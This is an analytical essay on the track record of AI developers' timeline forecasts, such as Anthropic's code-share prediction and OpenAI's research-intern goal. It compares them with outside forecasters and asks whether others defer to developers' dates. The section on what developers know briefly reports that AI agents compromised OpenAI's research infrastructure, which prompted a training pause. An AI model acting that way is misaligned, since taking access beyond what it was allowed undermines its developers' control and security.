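OpenAI has also changed the wording of its goal for March 2028. In June 2026, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that by then "we may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems" alongside human researchers. Three months later the company again spoke of creating an automated AI researcher by that date, which Fortune (2026) described as a system that could set its own research questions. An AI that ran a third of the company's experiments as instructed would arguably meet the June goal, but would not fit Fortune's description.

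### Dates that have passed

Amodei did not say whose code he meant. About seven months later, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research took the most generous reading, code at Anthropic itself, and concluded in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that the forecast had probably not come true. It estimated that AI wrote about 90% of the code that a minority of Anthropic's teams added to the company's codebase, but roughly 50% across the whole company. Amodei had told an interviewer that his forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When asked again, he said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly".

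Anthropic's later figures are also inconsistent. In February 2026 its chief product officer, Mike Krieger, said the share of its code written by Claude was "effectively 100%", according to The Indian Express' *‘Claude writing Claude’*. Company data covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* showed more than 80% of production code by the second quarter of 2026, and more than 90% if scripts and experimental code count. On the broader measure, Amodei's forecast had come true within about 15 months, rather than the three to six he expected. On the narrower measure, it may have taken longer. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* gives lower figures for other companies, 75% for Google and 20% to 30% for Microsoft, though companies count in different ways.

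OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its goal for the research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Nobody outside the company judged whether it had met the goal. "Under human direction" is an important qualification, because over the previous six months people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

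In a follow-up that November, also titled *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 35% of tasks of that length on their own in October, up from 13% in March. They completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) notes that some of the improvement may have come from researchers delegating different tasks. An assistant with this record could still fit OpenAI's definition of an intern, but someone who had expected a junior colleague who could work alone for days would probably say that OpenAI missed its goal.

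Developers' forecasts can also underestimate AI progress. OpenAI expected discoveries more significant than "very small" ones to begin in 2028, but in mathematics they came about two years early. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

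### What developers know

Developers see their models before anyone else does. OpenAI based its forecast of discoveries on what "our research progress appears to indicate", and Anthropic says it has a "front-row seat". Developers also know how much computing power they have ordered, while outsiders can only guess until the companies publish their plans. OpenAI announced its research goals together with plans for $1.4 trillion of computing infrastructure, and Anthropic told the White House in 2025 that training a single leading model would need about five gigawatts of power by 2027.

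This knowledge is probably most useful for short-range forecasts. An unreleased model shows what the public may be using in six months, and a data centre under construction shows roughly how much computing power will be available in two years. Neither shows whether a system that nobody has built will be able to choose good research questions in 2028. In the 1990s, the Fed's staff also had a clearer advantage in forecasting near-term inflation than in forecasting inflation a year ahead.

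Developers can also help make their forecasts come true, because they decide what to spend money and computing power on. If OpenAI falls behind on its automated researcher, it can move people and chips to the project. It can also slow down. In the summer of 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Whether a developer meets its forecast date therefore depends on its willingness to continue and on governments' willingness to let it, as well as on what is technically possible.

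### What developers gain

Forecasting an early date for a breakthrough can help an AI developer raise money. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* reported that OpenAI announced its research goals on the same day it completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise capital. An early date may also attract researchers who want to work where the breakthrough happens.

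These forecasts also strengthen developers' requests to governments. Anthropic's 2025 submission asked for tighter controls on chip exports, 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 and much more use of AI in federal agencies. A government that thought powerful AI was decades away would have had less reason to agree. The 2028 paper argues that the United States has limited time to secure its lead over China. The Decoder noted that Anthropic published it during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that predictions of imminent AGI, including those from people who wanted to slow AI down, gave AI companies free publicity and persuaded the White House that the technology was critical to national survival.

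But a company that sincerely believes powerful AI is two years away would also ask for power stations and export controls. Bad forecasts can harm developers too. Redwood Research pointed out that Anthropic's approach to reducing catastrophic risk depends partly on the public trusting what the company says about AI capabilities, and worried that Anthropic would be slow to admit an error about powerful AI.

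A predictable bias also does less damage than an unpredictable one. Suppose a developer's dates are on average one year too early, and the errors have a standard deviation of six months. A reader who takes the dates literally will have a mean squared error of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 years squared. A reader who knows about the bias and adds a year will have a mean squared error of only 0.25, one fifth as large. This correction works only if the developer's record is long enough to estimate the bias and the bias stays the same.

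### How other forecasters did

The best source of comparable forecasts is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Every month, the institute surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with exceptional records of predicting geopolitical events). It also surveys members of the public. Each question specifies a measure and a date, so anyone can check the answers later. Another source is a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 researchers with papers at leading AI conferences were asked when AI would reach various milestones.

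In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, himself a LEAP panellist, compared forecasts from both sources with what had happened. The table shows some of his examples. For the coding test, it uses figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Annualised revenue is a company's current revenue rate expressed as a yearly total.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
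|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
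| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in September 2026 |

Some of these errors are small. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the coding test had only 15 problems, so the jump to 33% meant solving five of them. Superforecasters were also fairly close on revenue. The mathematics errors are much larger. Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, but they were nearly there in September 2026. The researchers in the 2024 survey expected AI to need about 29 years to solve a famous problem, but OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in less than two years. Todd,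 who was more optimistic than most, gave this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast about code fits this, at least on the broader measure. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

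Forecasters outside the AI companies could do well without inside information. Epoch AI analysed forecasts for the end of 2025 by 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through the newsletter and social media posts of the website AI Digest. Their median forecast for the best score on the AI test FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual figure was 40.7%. They were also close on three of the four other AI tests. They badly underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined $16 billion when the figure was $30.4 billion. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and this half was no more accurate at forecasting one year ahead than the rest.

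Another comparison is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which independent forecasters described very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July. At 75%, a development that the scenario put a year away would take 16 months. Although the scenario was too early on most measures, it was too low on revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

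### How much the record proves

Company leaders look more accurate when their forecasts are scored by how late they came true than when they are scored only as hits or misses. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true. Three of the four misses came from company leaders: Amodei on code, Altman on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk on AI becoming smarter than any human by the end of that year. The tally treats a forecast that comes true a few months late the same as one that never comes true.

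Both approaches have selection bias. People remember high-profile predictions partly because they were extreme, which makes the Ledger's sample look worse than a typical one. Todd chose which statements to compare after he knew the outcomes, and critics had accused his 2025 article on AGI of repeating company hype. The comparison with LEAP is also uneven because LEAP panellists had to give numbers for questions someone else had written, while company leaders chose their own subjects and wording. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published answers to the LEAP questions, researchers could compare the forecasts fairly.

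One resolved forecast provides little evidence. Redwood Research read Amodei's statement as giving a 65% chance that AI would write 90% of Anthropic's code within six months. That didn't happen, so on that reading he gave the actual outcome a 35% chance. A sceptic who thought his forecast 25% likely to come true would have given the actual outcome a 75% chance, about twice as much. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now think the sceptic's view about twice as likely to be right as Amodei's.

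These twenty forecasts are not independent, so they are much less informative than twenty independent ones would be. Todd attributes many of the errors to a single uncertainty in early 2025, whether AI progress would continue at the faster pace it had reached in 2024. It did, so people who had expected it to were closer on mathematics, coding and task length. Ten forecast errors that have a correlation of 0.5 with one another provide only as much information about a group's average bias as 1.8 independent errors would, and a hundred provide only as much as 2. Company leaders may understand AI better than superforecasters do, or they may always expect fast progress and have made these forecasts during a fast period.

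An earlier analysis for Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament had underestimated AI's test scores but overestimated computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that popular forecasts rely on tidy tests and greatly overestimate what AI can do in real work. He points to OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied. This gap between tests and real work may matter for the developers' forecasts that have not yet come due, because most of them concern real work.

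### Dates still to come

Anthropic's date for powerful AI is the next major test of developers' forecasts. Its March 2025 web page gave late 2026 or early 2027, while the submission allowed for all of 2027. AI already meets part of the definition in mathematics, but Anthropic still expects powerful AI "in the next few years", according to a page that links to its 2028 paper. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* asked why Amodei's earlier date of 2026 or 2027 had become 2028. The dates are compatible, because systems that arrive in 2027 will have arrived by 2028, but a reader who had relied on the earlier date would want to know whether the company had changed its mind.

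Legg's forecast will be settled at the end of 2027 if people can agree on what counts as minimal AGI. Hassabis's forecast of two to three years ends between October 2028 and October 2029. The Ledger still lists an older forecast of his, of five to ten years, as open.

OpenAI's automated researcher will test whether AI can come up with its own research ideas, which current systems have barely done. Infobae reports that researchers working on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, credited people with all of its central ideas. Some described developing ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released that November, in conversation with the company's coding agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long, while others complained that agents lacked judgement about what was worth investigating.

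Todd's rule of thumb has two versions, which give very different dates for a goal this far ahead. OpenAI announced its March 2028 goal for an automated researcher 29 months in advance. If company leaders' dates slip by up to a year, no matter how far ahead they are, the researcher should arrive by March 2029. If progress takes up to three times as long as leaders predict, it could arrive as late as January 2033. Both versions fit forecasts made six months ahead equally well, so we can't yet tell from the record which one to use.

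## Whether other forecasters follow the AI developers

The most direct test would be to show an AI developer's predicted date to a random selection of forecasters, hide it from the rest, and compare the two groups' forecasts. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The evidence comes from similar experiments on the public, what forecasters say about whom they trust, and how their own predictions have changed.

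### Experiments on the public

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth saw no date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the dates hardly changed when people expected job losses to happen. Reading any of the three forecasts made people somewhat more worried about unemployment, but nearer dates generally did not worry them more than distant ones, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Only the 2060 forecast had a significant effect by itself. The researchers suggest that people may have found the 2060 forecast more credible. If so, a very early date may make a forecast less influential.

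In *Expecting Job Replacement by GenAI*, Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025) asked full-time workers in the United States and Japan what share of jobs generative AI would replace within one, five and ten years. They then told a randomly chosen half that a well-known study put the figure at 47%, told the rest 14%, and asked everyone again. For the ten-year forecast, each extra point in the study's figure raised the average answer by 0.07 points in the United States and 0.11 in Japan. Workers told 47% therefore answered, on average, only 2.3 points higher in the United States and 3.6 in Japan than similar workers told 14%. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, answers had moved by 0.36 points for each point of difference between random numbers from a wheel.

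The effect was probably small partly because the workers had already committed to a number. About half of the Americans and 59% of the Japanese did not change their ten-year forecast. Americans who were confident in their first answer moved about a third as far as the others, which is consistent with Bayes' rule if their confidence was justified. The study's figure also had no date, so workers may not have known which of their forecasts it applied to.

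AI experts may be hard to persuade too. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 111 of them rated their agreement with statements before and after a short reading about AI safety, and the readings made no significant difference to their ratings. But the readings contained arguments, not a company's timeline. Fossett (2026), in *Anticipating AI*, registered a randomised trial on beliefs about AI progress that was due to end in September 2026, but the public registration omits the design so that participants don't learn about it.

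None of these experiments used a forecast from an AI developer. A professional forecaster who knows that OpenAI has unreleased models might give the company's predicted dates much more weight than a worker gives to an unnamed study.

### Whom forecasters say they trust

*Deference on AI timelines* reports a survey from October 2022. It asked users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss risks from AI, whose views on timelines they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. The 91 respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as any other answer. Cotra had built a forecasting model for the funder Open Philanthropy that estimated when enough computing power would be available to match benchmarks based on the human brain. The next most common answers were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky.

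None of these people ran a company that trained leading AI models. Kokotajlo has worked at OpenAI, but respondents named him, not the company. The survey therefore shows that respondents deferred to individual researchers, and it provides no evidence that they took their dates from developers.

The survey was also small, and anyone on the forums could answer it. People with views of their own had more reason to take part, and some may have been reluctant to admit that they had none. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much thought it takes to make a borrowed view independent. The survey took place a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and more than two years before Anthropic gave the White House a date for powerful AI, so forecasters may defer to different people now.

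*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a post that advertised the survey, argues that few people who state a timeline have worked it out themselves. Its author suspects that people treat one another's dates as separate evidence when most come from the same ten or so people. This could make people overconfident and lead groups who talk mainly to one another to converge on a date without good reason.

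The loss of information could be large. Suppose a hundred people repeat the estimates of ten independent researchers, with ten people following each. Their average is only as reliable as ten independent estimates, so its typical error is about three times what a reader would expect from a hundred independent estimates. If half the people follow one researcher and the rest divide evenly among the other nine, the average is only as reliable as 3.6 independent estimates. The survey's organisers saw a version of this problem in their own results and put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in a single cluster because their views depended on similar assumptions.

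Developers can still influence such a network through the few people at its centre. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) opens by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, but it uses those predictions to explain why the subject matters. It says the scenario was informed by trend extrapolation, war games, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes. Kokotajlo had also written a similar scenario in 2021, well before these predictions.

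### A panel that kept its distance

Most forecasters do not seem to anchor strongly on the developers' dates. Company leaders were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the first report on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, found that the vast majority of the 339 experts' forecasts implied much slower progress. Experts who worked in industry gave similar forecasts to economists, computer scientists and policy specialists, although only about a quarter of the industry group worked for one of five leading AI companies. In a separate study by the institute, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid progress.

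The panel's forecasts were still far from the developers' in spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and expected it in 2050 if it arrived by then. Superforecasters gave the same probability and a median year of 2047. Together, the experts' two answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and an even chance only in the late 2050s.

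Part of the gap comes from definitions. The panel counts a system as AGI only if it is on sale, costs no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could meet Anthropic's definition of powerful AI, which requires Nobel-level ability in most disciplines, and still fail this test because it cost too much or performed badly in one occupation. A footnote in the same post describes AGI differently, as beating the best humans at the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

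*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, shows how much forecasts can depend on definitions. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median date |
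|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | A leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than AI coding | November 2027 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | The same | January 2030 |
| Metaculus users, early 2026 | The site's own AGI criteria, less demanding than many | About 2033 |
| Scott Alexander, co-author of *AI 2027*, June 2026 | AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge jobs | 2034 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The panel's AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 |
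| Experts, spring 2026 | The panel's AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 |

The panel's question was also unusual in asking when more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI existed. A panelist who expected the others to be slow to admit it should therefore give a later date than she expected for AGI itself. The first report had similarly asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of slow, moderate or rapid progress. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the report first presented as a 23% probability. But someone who is certain that 23% of panelists will choose a scenario has not given that scenario a 23% chance. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed this out.

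One critic also argued that the survey itself could have anchored respondents towards faster forecasts, because even its "slow" scenario described impressive progress. Others doubted this, since respondents did not treat the slow scenario as hard to reach. Neither dispute affects the panel's median dates for AGI, which come from a different question.

A late date also doesn't rule out influence from the developers. If a panelist's own research points to about 2055 and she gives a developer's date of 2028 a weight of 0.2, she will forecast about 2050. A panelist who ignores the developer and whose research points to 2050 will give the same forecast. The gap between the panel's forecast and the developers' is therefore good evidence that few experts simply copied the developers, but weaker evidence that the developers had no effect.

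### Small revisions

In summer 2025 and again about nine months later, the institute also asked the same people how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. They rated it on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Of the 264 people who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

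One point is a wide margin on this scale, since it separates electricity from agriculture. But almost as many experts made large downward revisions as large upward ones, so the panel did not rush towards the developers' view. The clearest change was in the level each expert thought most likely, where the share choosing electricity rose from 38% to 53%.

It is hard to say whether these revisions were too small. If forecasters use new information fully, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. A series of small increases would therefore suggest that the panel was reacting too slowly, but a single increase cannot show this. The panel's forecasts of AI's coding ability were cautious, however. Before the survey closed in May, the evaluation group METR had already tested a model that could complete tasks almost as long as experts expected by the end of 2026.

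### The same evidence

Forecasters who never read a developer's prediction might still move towards it, because they can see the same progress in AI. In the 2022 version of the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the surveyed researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans was 2060, and a year later it was 2047. That change came well before Anthropic and OpenAI published most of the dates that people now discuss.

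The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, provides a more detailed test because it explains its revisions. Sarma and colleagues note that Kokotajlo moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. In 2026, he and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates earlier. The table gives their medians for an "automated coder", the first milestone in the previous table.

| Forecaster | Start of 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
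|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster progress in AI coding. METR had revised its measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete, and new models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for this length from 5.5 months to 4. After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he also decided that an automated coder would need to handle one-year tasks rather than three-year ones.

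Kokotajlo and colleagues write that researchers they respect at AI companies kept predicting automated AI research sooner than they did themselves. They gave these predictions some weight but not "too much", because many other researchers expected it later. In a footnote, they reason that if nobody at the companies had expected an automated coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then.

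This reasoning works even if companies tend to exaggerate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that automated coders are near. Company researchers would predict them with 90% probability if that is true and, because of optimism or incentives, with 60% probability if it is false. Hearing the prediction should raise a forecaster's estimate from 50% to 60%, while hearing no such prediction should lower it to 20%. A forecaster should therefore raise their estimate only a little when a developer predicts rapid progress, but lower it a lot if the developer stops predicting it.

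*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a method that relies partly on developers' data. The method starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An April survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of four times. METR's study found 1.04 to 1.2 times, but it was probably biased downwards because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo chose a speedup of two times.

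He assumed that the speed-up above normal, which is 1 when programmers work at twice their normal speed, doubles every five months. An automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times, or 19 above normal. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so this simple version of the method gives May 2028. If he had used Anthropic's fourfold speed-up and the 3.5-month doubling time that he derived from its surveys, the answer would have been about nine months, or May 2027. Discounting the company's figures therefore delayed his date by a year.

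These explanations suggest shared evidence rather than copying, as does the earlier move to 2030, when Kokotajlo was moving away from the developers' dates. But people usually can't tell when they have anchored, so their stated reasons are not conclusive. The evidence is also less independent than it looks, because METR tests the developers' models, and the staff surveys and revenue figures come from the developers themselves. If the tests exaggerate what AI can do in real work, developers and outside forecasters will make the same mistake without copying each other.

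### Too much weight or too little

Published forecasts from AI developers inform other forecasters more through their data than through their dates. Kokotajlo could compare Anthropic's staff survey with other estimates, adjust for likely bias and put the result into his own model. Outsiders can check little when a developer publishes only a date. The date may still be informative, because it can reflect what the developer has learned from unreleased models, but readers cannot tell to what extent it does.

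Specialist forecasters show little sign of giving developers' dates too much weight. Most of the expert panel stayed decades away from those dates, and the forum users deferred to people other than the developers. A cascade is more plausible among people who hear many similar dates without knowing where they came from, as the argument about ten people suggests. If the ten had moved their own dates towards the developers', their followers would be giving the developers weight without realising it.

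Developers' dates do not seem to have discouraged research either. The heads of AI companies made striking predictions, and *AI 2027* describes what those predictions might mean. Murphy and colleagues present their panel as a way to replace bold claims with forecasts that anyone can check. Outsiders cannot get some of the most useful information, such as how unreleased models perform, so a published date does not stop them from gathering it. A respected timeline model from outside the companies is more likely to discourage research. Sarma and colleagues note that single teams or individuals typically produce the influential timeline models, and that few independent researchers have tried to reproduce them.

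The panel's forecasts may be far from the developers' because of anti-herding, or simply because the panelists disagree with the developers. Some forecasters have reasons to keep their distance, such as the accusations of repeating company hype that Todd faced. The standard test for anti-herding doesn't help much, because it relies on having forecasts on both sides of the developers', and almost all the outside forecasts predict slower progress than the developers do. One period of unexpectedly fast progress would make the outside forecasts look too far from the developers', even if every forecaster had been honest and careful.

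The recent record suggests that many forecasters gave too little weight to developers' forecasts, since Todd found company leaders only slightly too optimistic and most others too cautious. In the panel's first report, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Less than a year later, an AI system solved one. A forecaster who had moved partway towards the developers' forecasts would have done better on mathematics and coding, but might not have done better on employment or economic output, where cautious forecasts held up well. Employment and output are closer to the panel's definition of AGI, which includes cost and covers every kind of desk job.

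### When policymakers follow

The clearest case of someone following the developers is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In May 2025, she said that AI had been expected to approach human reasoning around 2050, but that the Commission now expected this in 2026. Scientists who objected wrote in an open letter to her, reprinted in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), that the Commission had disclosed, after a lengthy process, that she had relied on statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reported that the signatories regarded these statements as marketing.

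Von der Leyen moved almost all the way from the old date to the new one. Under Bayes' rule, that would be right only if the company chiefs' information was far more precise than all the information behind the old date. All three chiefs also had a financial interest in the answer. But her forecast was not absurd, since AI's recent results in mathematics fit her date better than they fit 2050.

*AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) argues that such predictions have affected policy as well as speeches. It cites the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects the next generation of leading models to bring a leap in capabilities. A government that believes this may invest in computing power, which could help bring about the leap.

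Sarma and colleagues call this effect reflexivity. Forecasts of rapid progress attract money and skilled people, which may speed up AI, while pessimistic forecasts may reduce investment. Their main historical example is Moore's Law, which started as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving. The semiconductor industry later based its plans on it, and companies believed they would fall behind if they didn't match it. The forecast came true partly because companies were working to the same schedule.

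A forecast can also delay what it predicts. If governments regulate AI because of an early forecast, powerful AI may arrive later than it otherwise would, and the forecast will look too early even if it was technically sound. Similarly, if a central bank projects high inflation at constant interest rates and then raises rates, inflation may turn out lower than projected. Lifland and colleagues deal with this problem by stating that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a reader who expects regulation to slow development by a year should add a year to their dates.

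Forecasters read one another's work, which also makes their agreement harder to interpret. Sarma and colleagues treat the move towards earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and computing models as a strong signal because the methods are independent. But they also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. Their report has a link to the developers as well, because language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of its text, which people then checked and revised.

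### Attention fixed on one date

A prominent date can distract people without changing their forecasts. Many readers took *AI 2027* to mean that its authors expected AGI in 2027. *AI 2027* added a note in November 2025 saying that 2027 had been its authors' most likely single year, while their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot when a forecast has a long tail, and neither shows how wide the forecast is. In August 2026 Lifland put a 10% chance on an automated coder by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070.

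The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause development of leading AI models, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that most new timeline estimates do not affect what people should do. Someone who already supports a pause will support it whether AGI is three years away or six. The essay accepts that a careful estimate can guide a person's work, but suggests that people keep returning to timelines because forecasting feels like a game.

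Sarma and colleagues partly agree, saying that the difference between 2027 and 2030 has limited practical importance for policymakers. But they also say that on the shortest timelines, many of the research programmes they recommend would not be ready in time. How much a date matters depends on how long the planned action takes, so the difference is very important for anyone deciding whether to start a three-year programme.

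The word "AGI" can distract people too. AI has improved very unevenly, and a system that outperforms humans in 80% of fields may be close to AGI or far from it, depending on which fields remain. Sarma and colleagues suggest planning around observable events, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks without help, or automating more than half of AI research. Forecasters who disagree about what AGI is or when it will arrive could still agree on whether such an event has happened.

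### How to report a timeline

A forecaster can make her timeline more useful by giving two numbers, one based on her own reasoning and one that also accounts for other people's views. Suppose Ann expects AGI in 2035. Ben's own work suggests 2045, but he respects Ann's judgment and reports 2040. Someone who averages the two published dates gets 2037 or 2038 and has unknowingly given Ann's work three-quarters of the weight. If Ben publishes both numbers, the reader can average 2035 and 2045 and get 2040. Ben's 2040 may still be his best forecast, and he should use it for his own decisions.

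He should also name the people he defers to. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests honest ways to do this. A person might say that she spent half an hour putting her own numbers into Cotra's model, that she simply accepts Cotra's date, or that she has no view and doesn't know whom to trust. Kokotajlo did something similar in August 2026 when he explained that he had chosen a doubling time of five months, longer than Anthropic's surveys suggested, partly because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, thought progress was slower.

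Forecasters also need to say what they are forecasting and how uncertain they are. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge jobs, and gives a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He explains what could make it come earlier or later, and says that his later dates partly reflect respect for people who disagree with him. He separately forecasts how long AI would then take to do half of those jobs in practice, with an even chance of less than ten years, so readers interested in employment can see that 2034 is the wrong date to use.

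An AI developer that expects an automated researcher by 2028 could say what the system must be able to do, how likely it thinks it is to meet that date, and whether the date assumes new funding or no new regulation. It could also publish the evidence behind the date, such as how much of its research AI already does and how often people have to step in. Outsiders could then decide how much weight to give the evidence and revise that judgment when new figures appear. Sarma and colleagues point out that a company may not want to release such figures on its own, because of competition and the attention of regulators. They suggest that developers agree on common measures, either among themselves or through a government.
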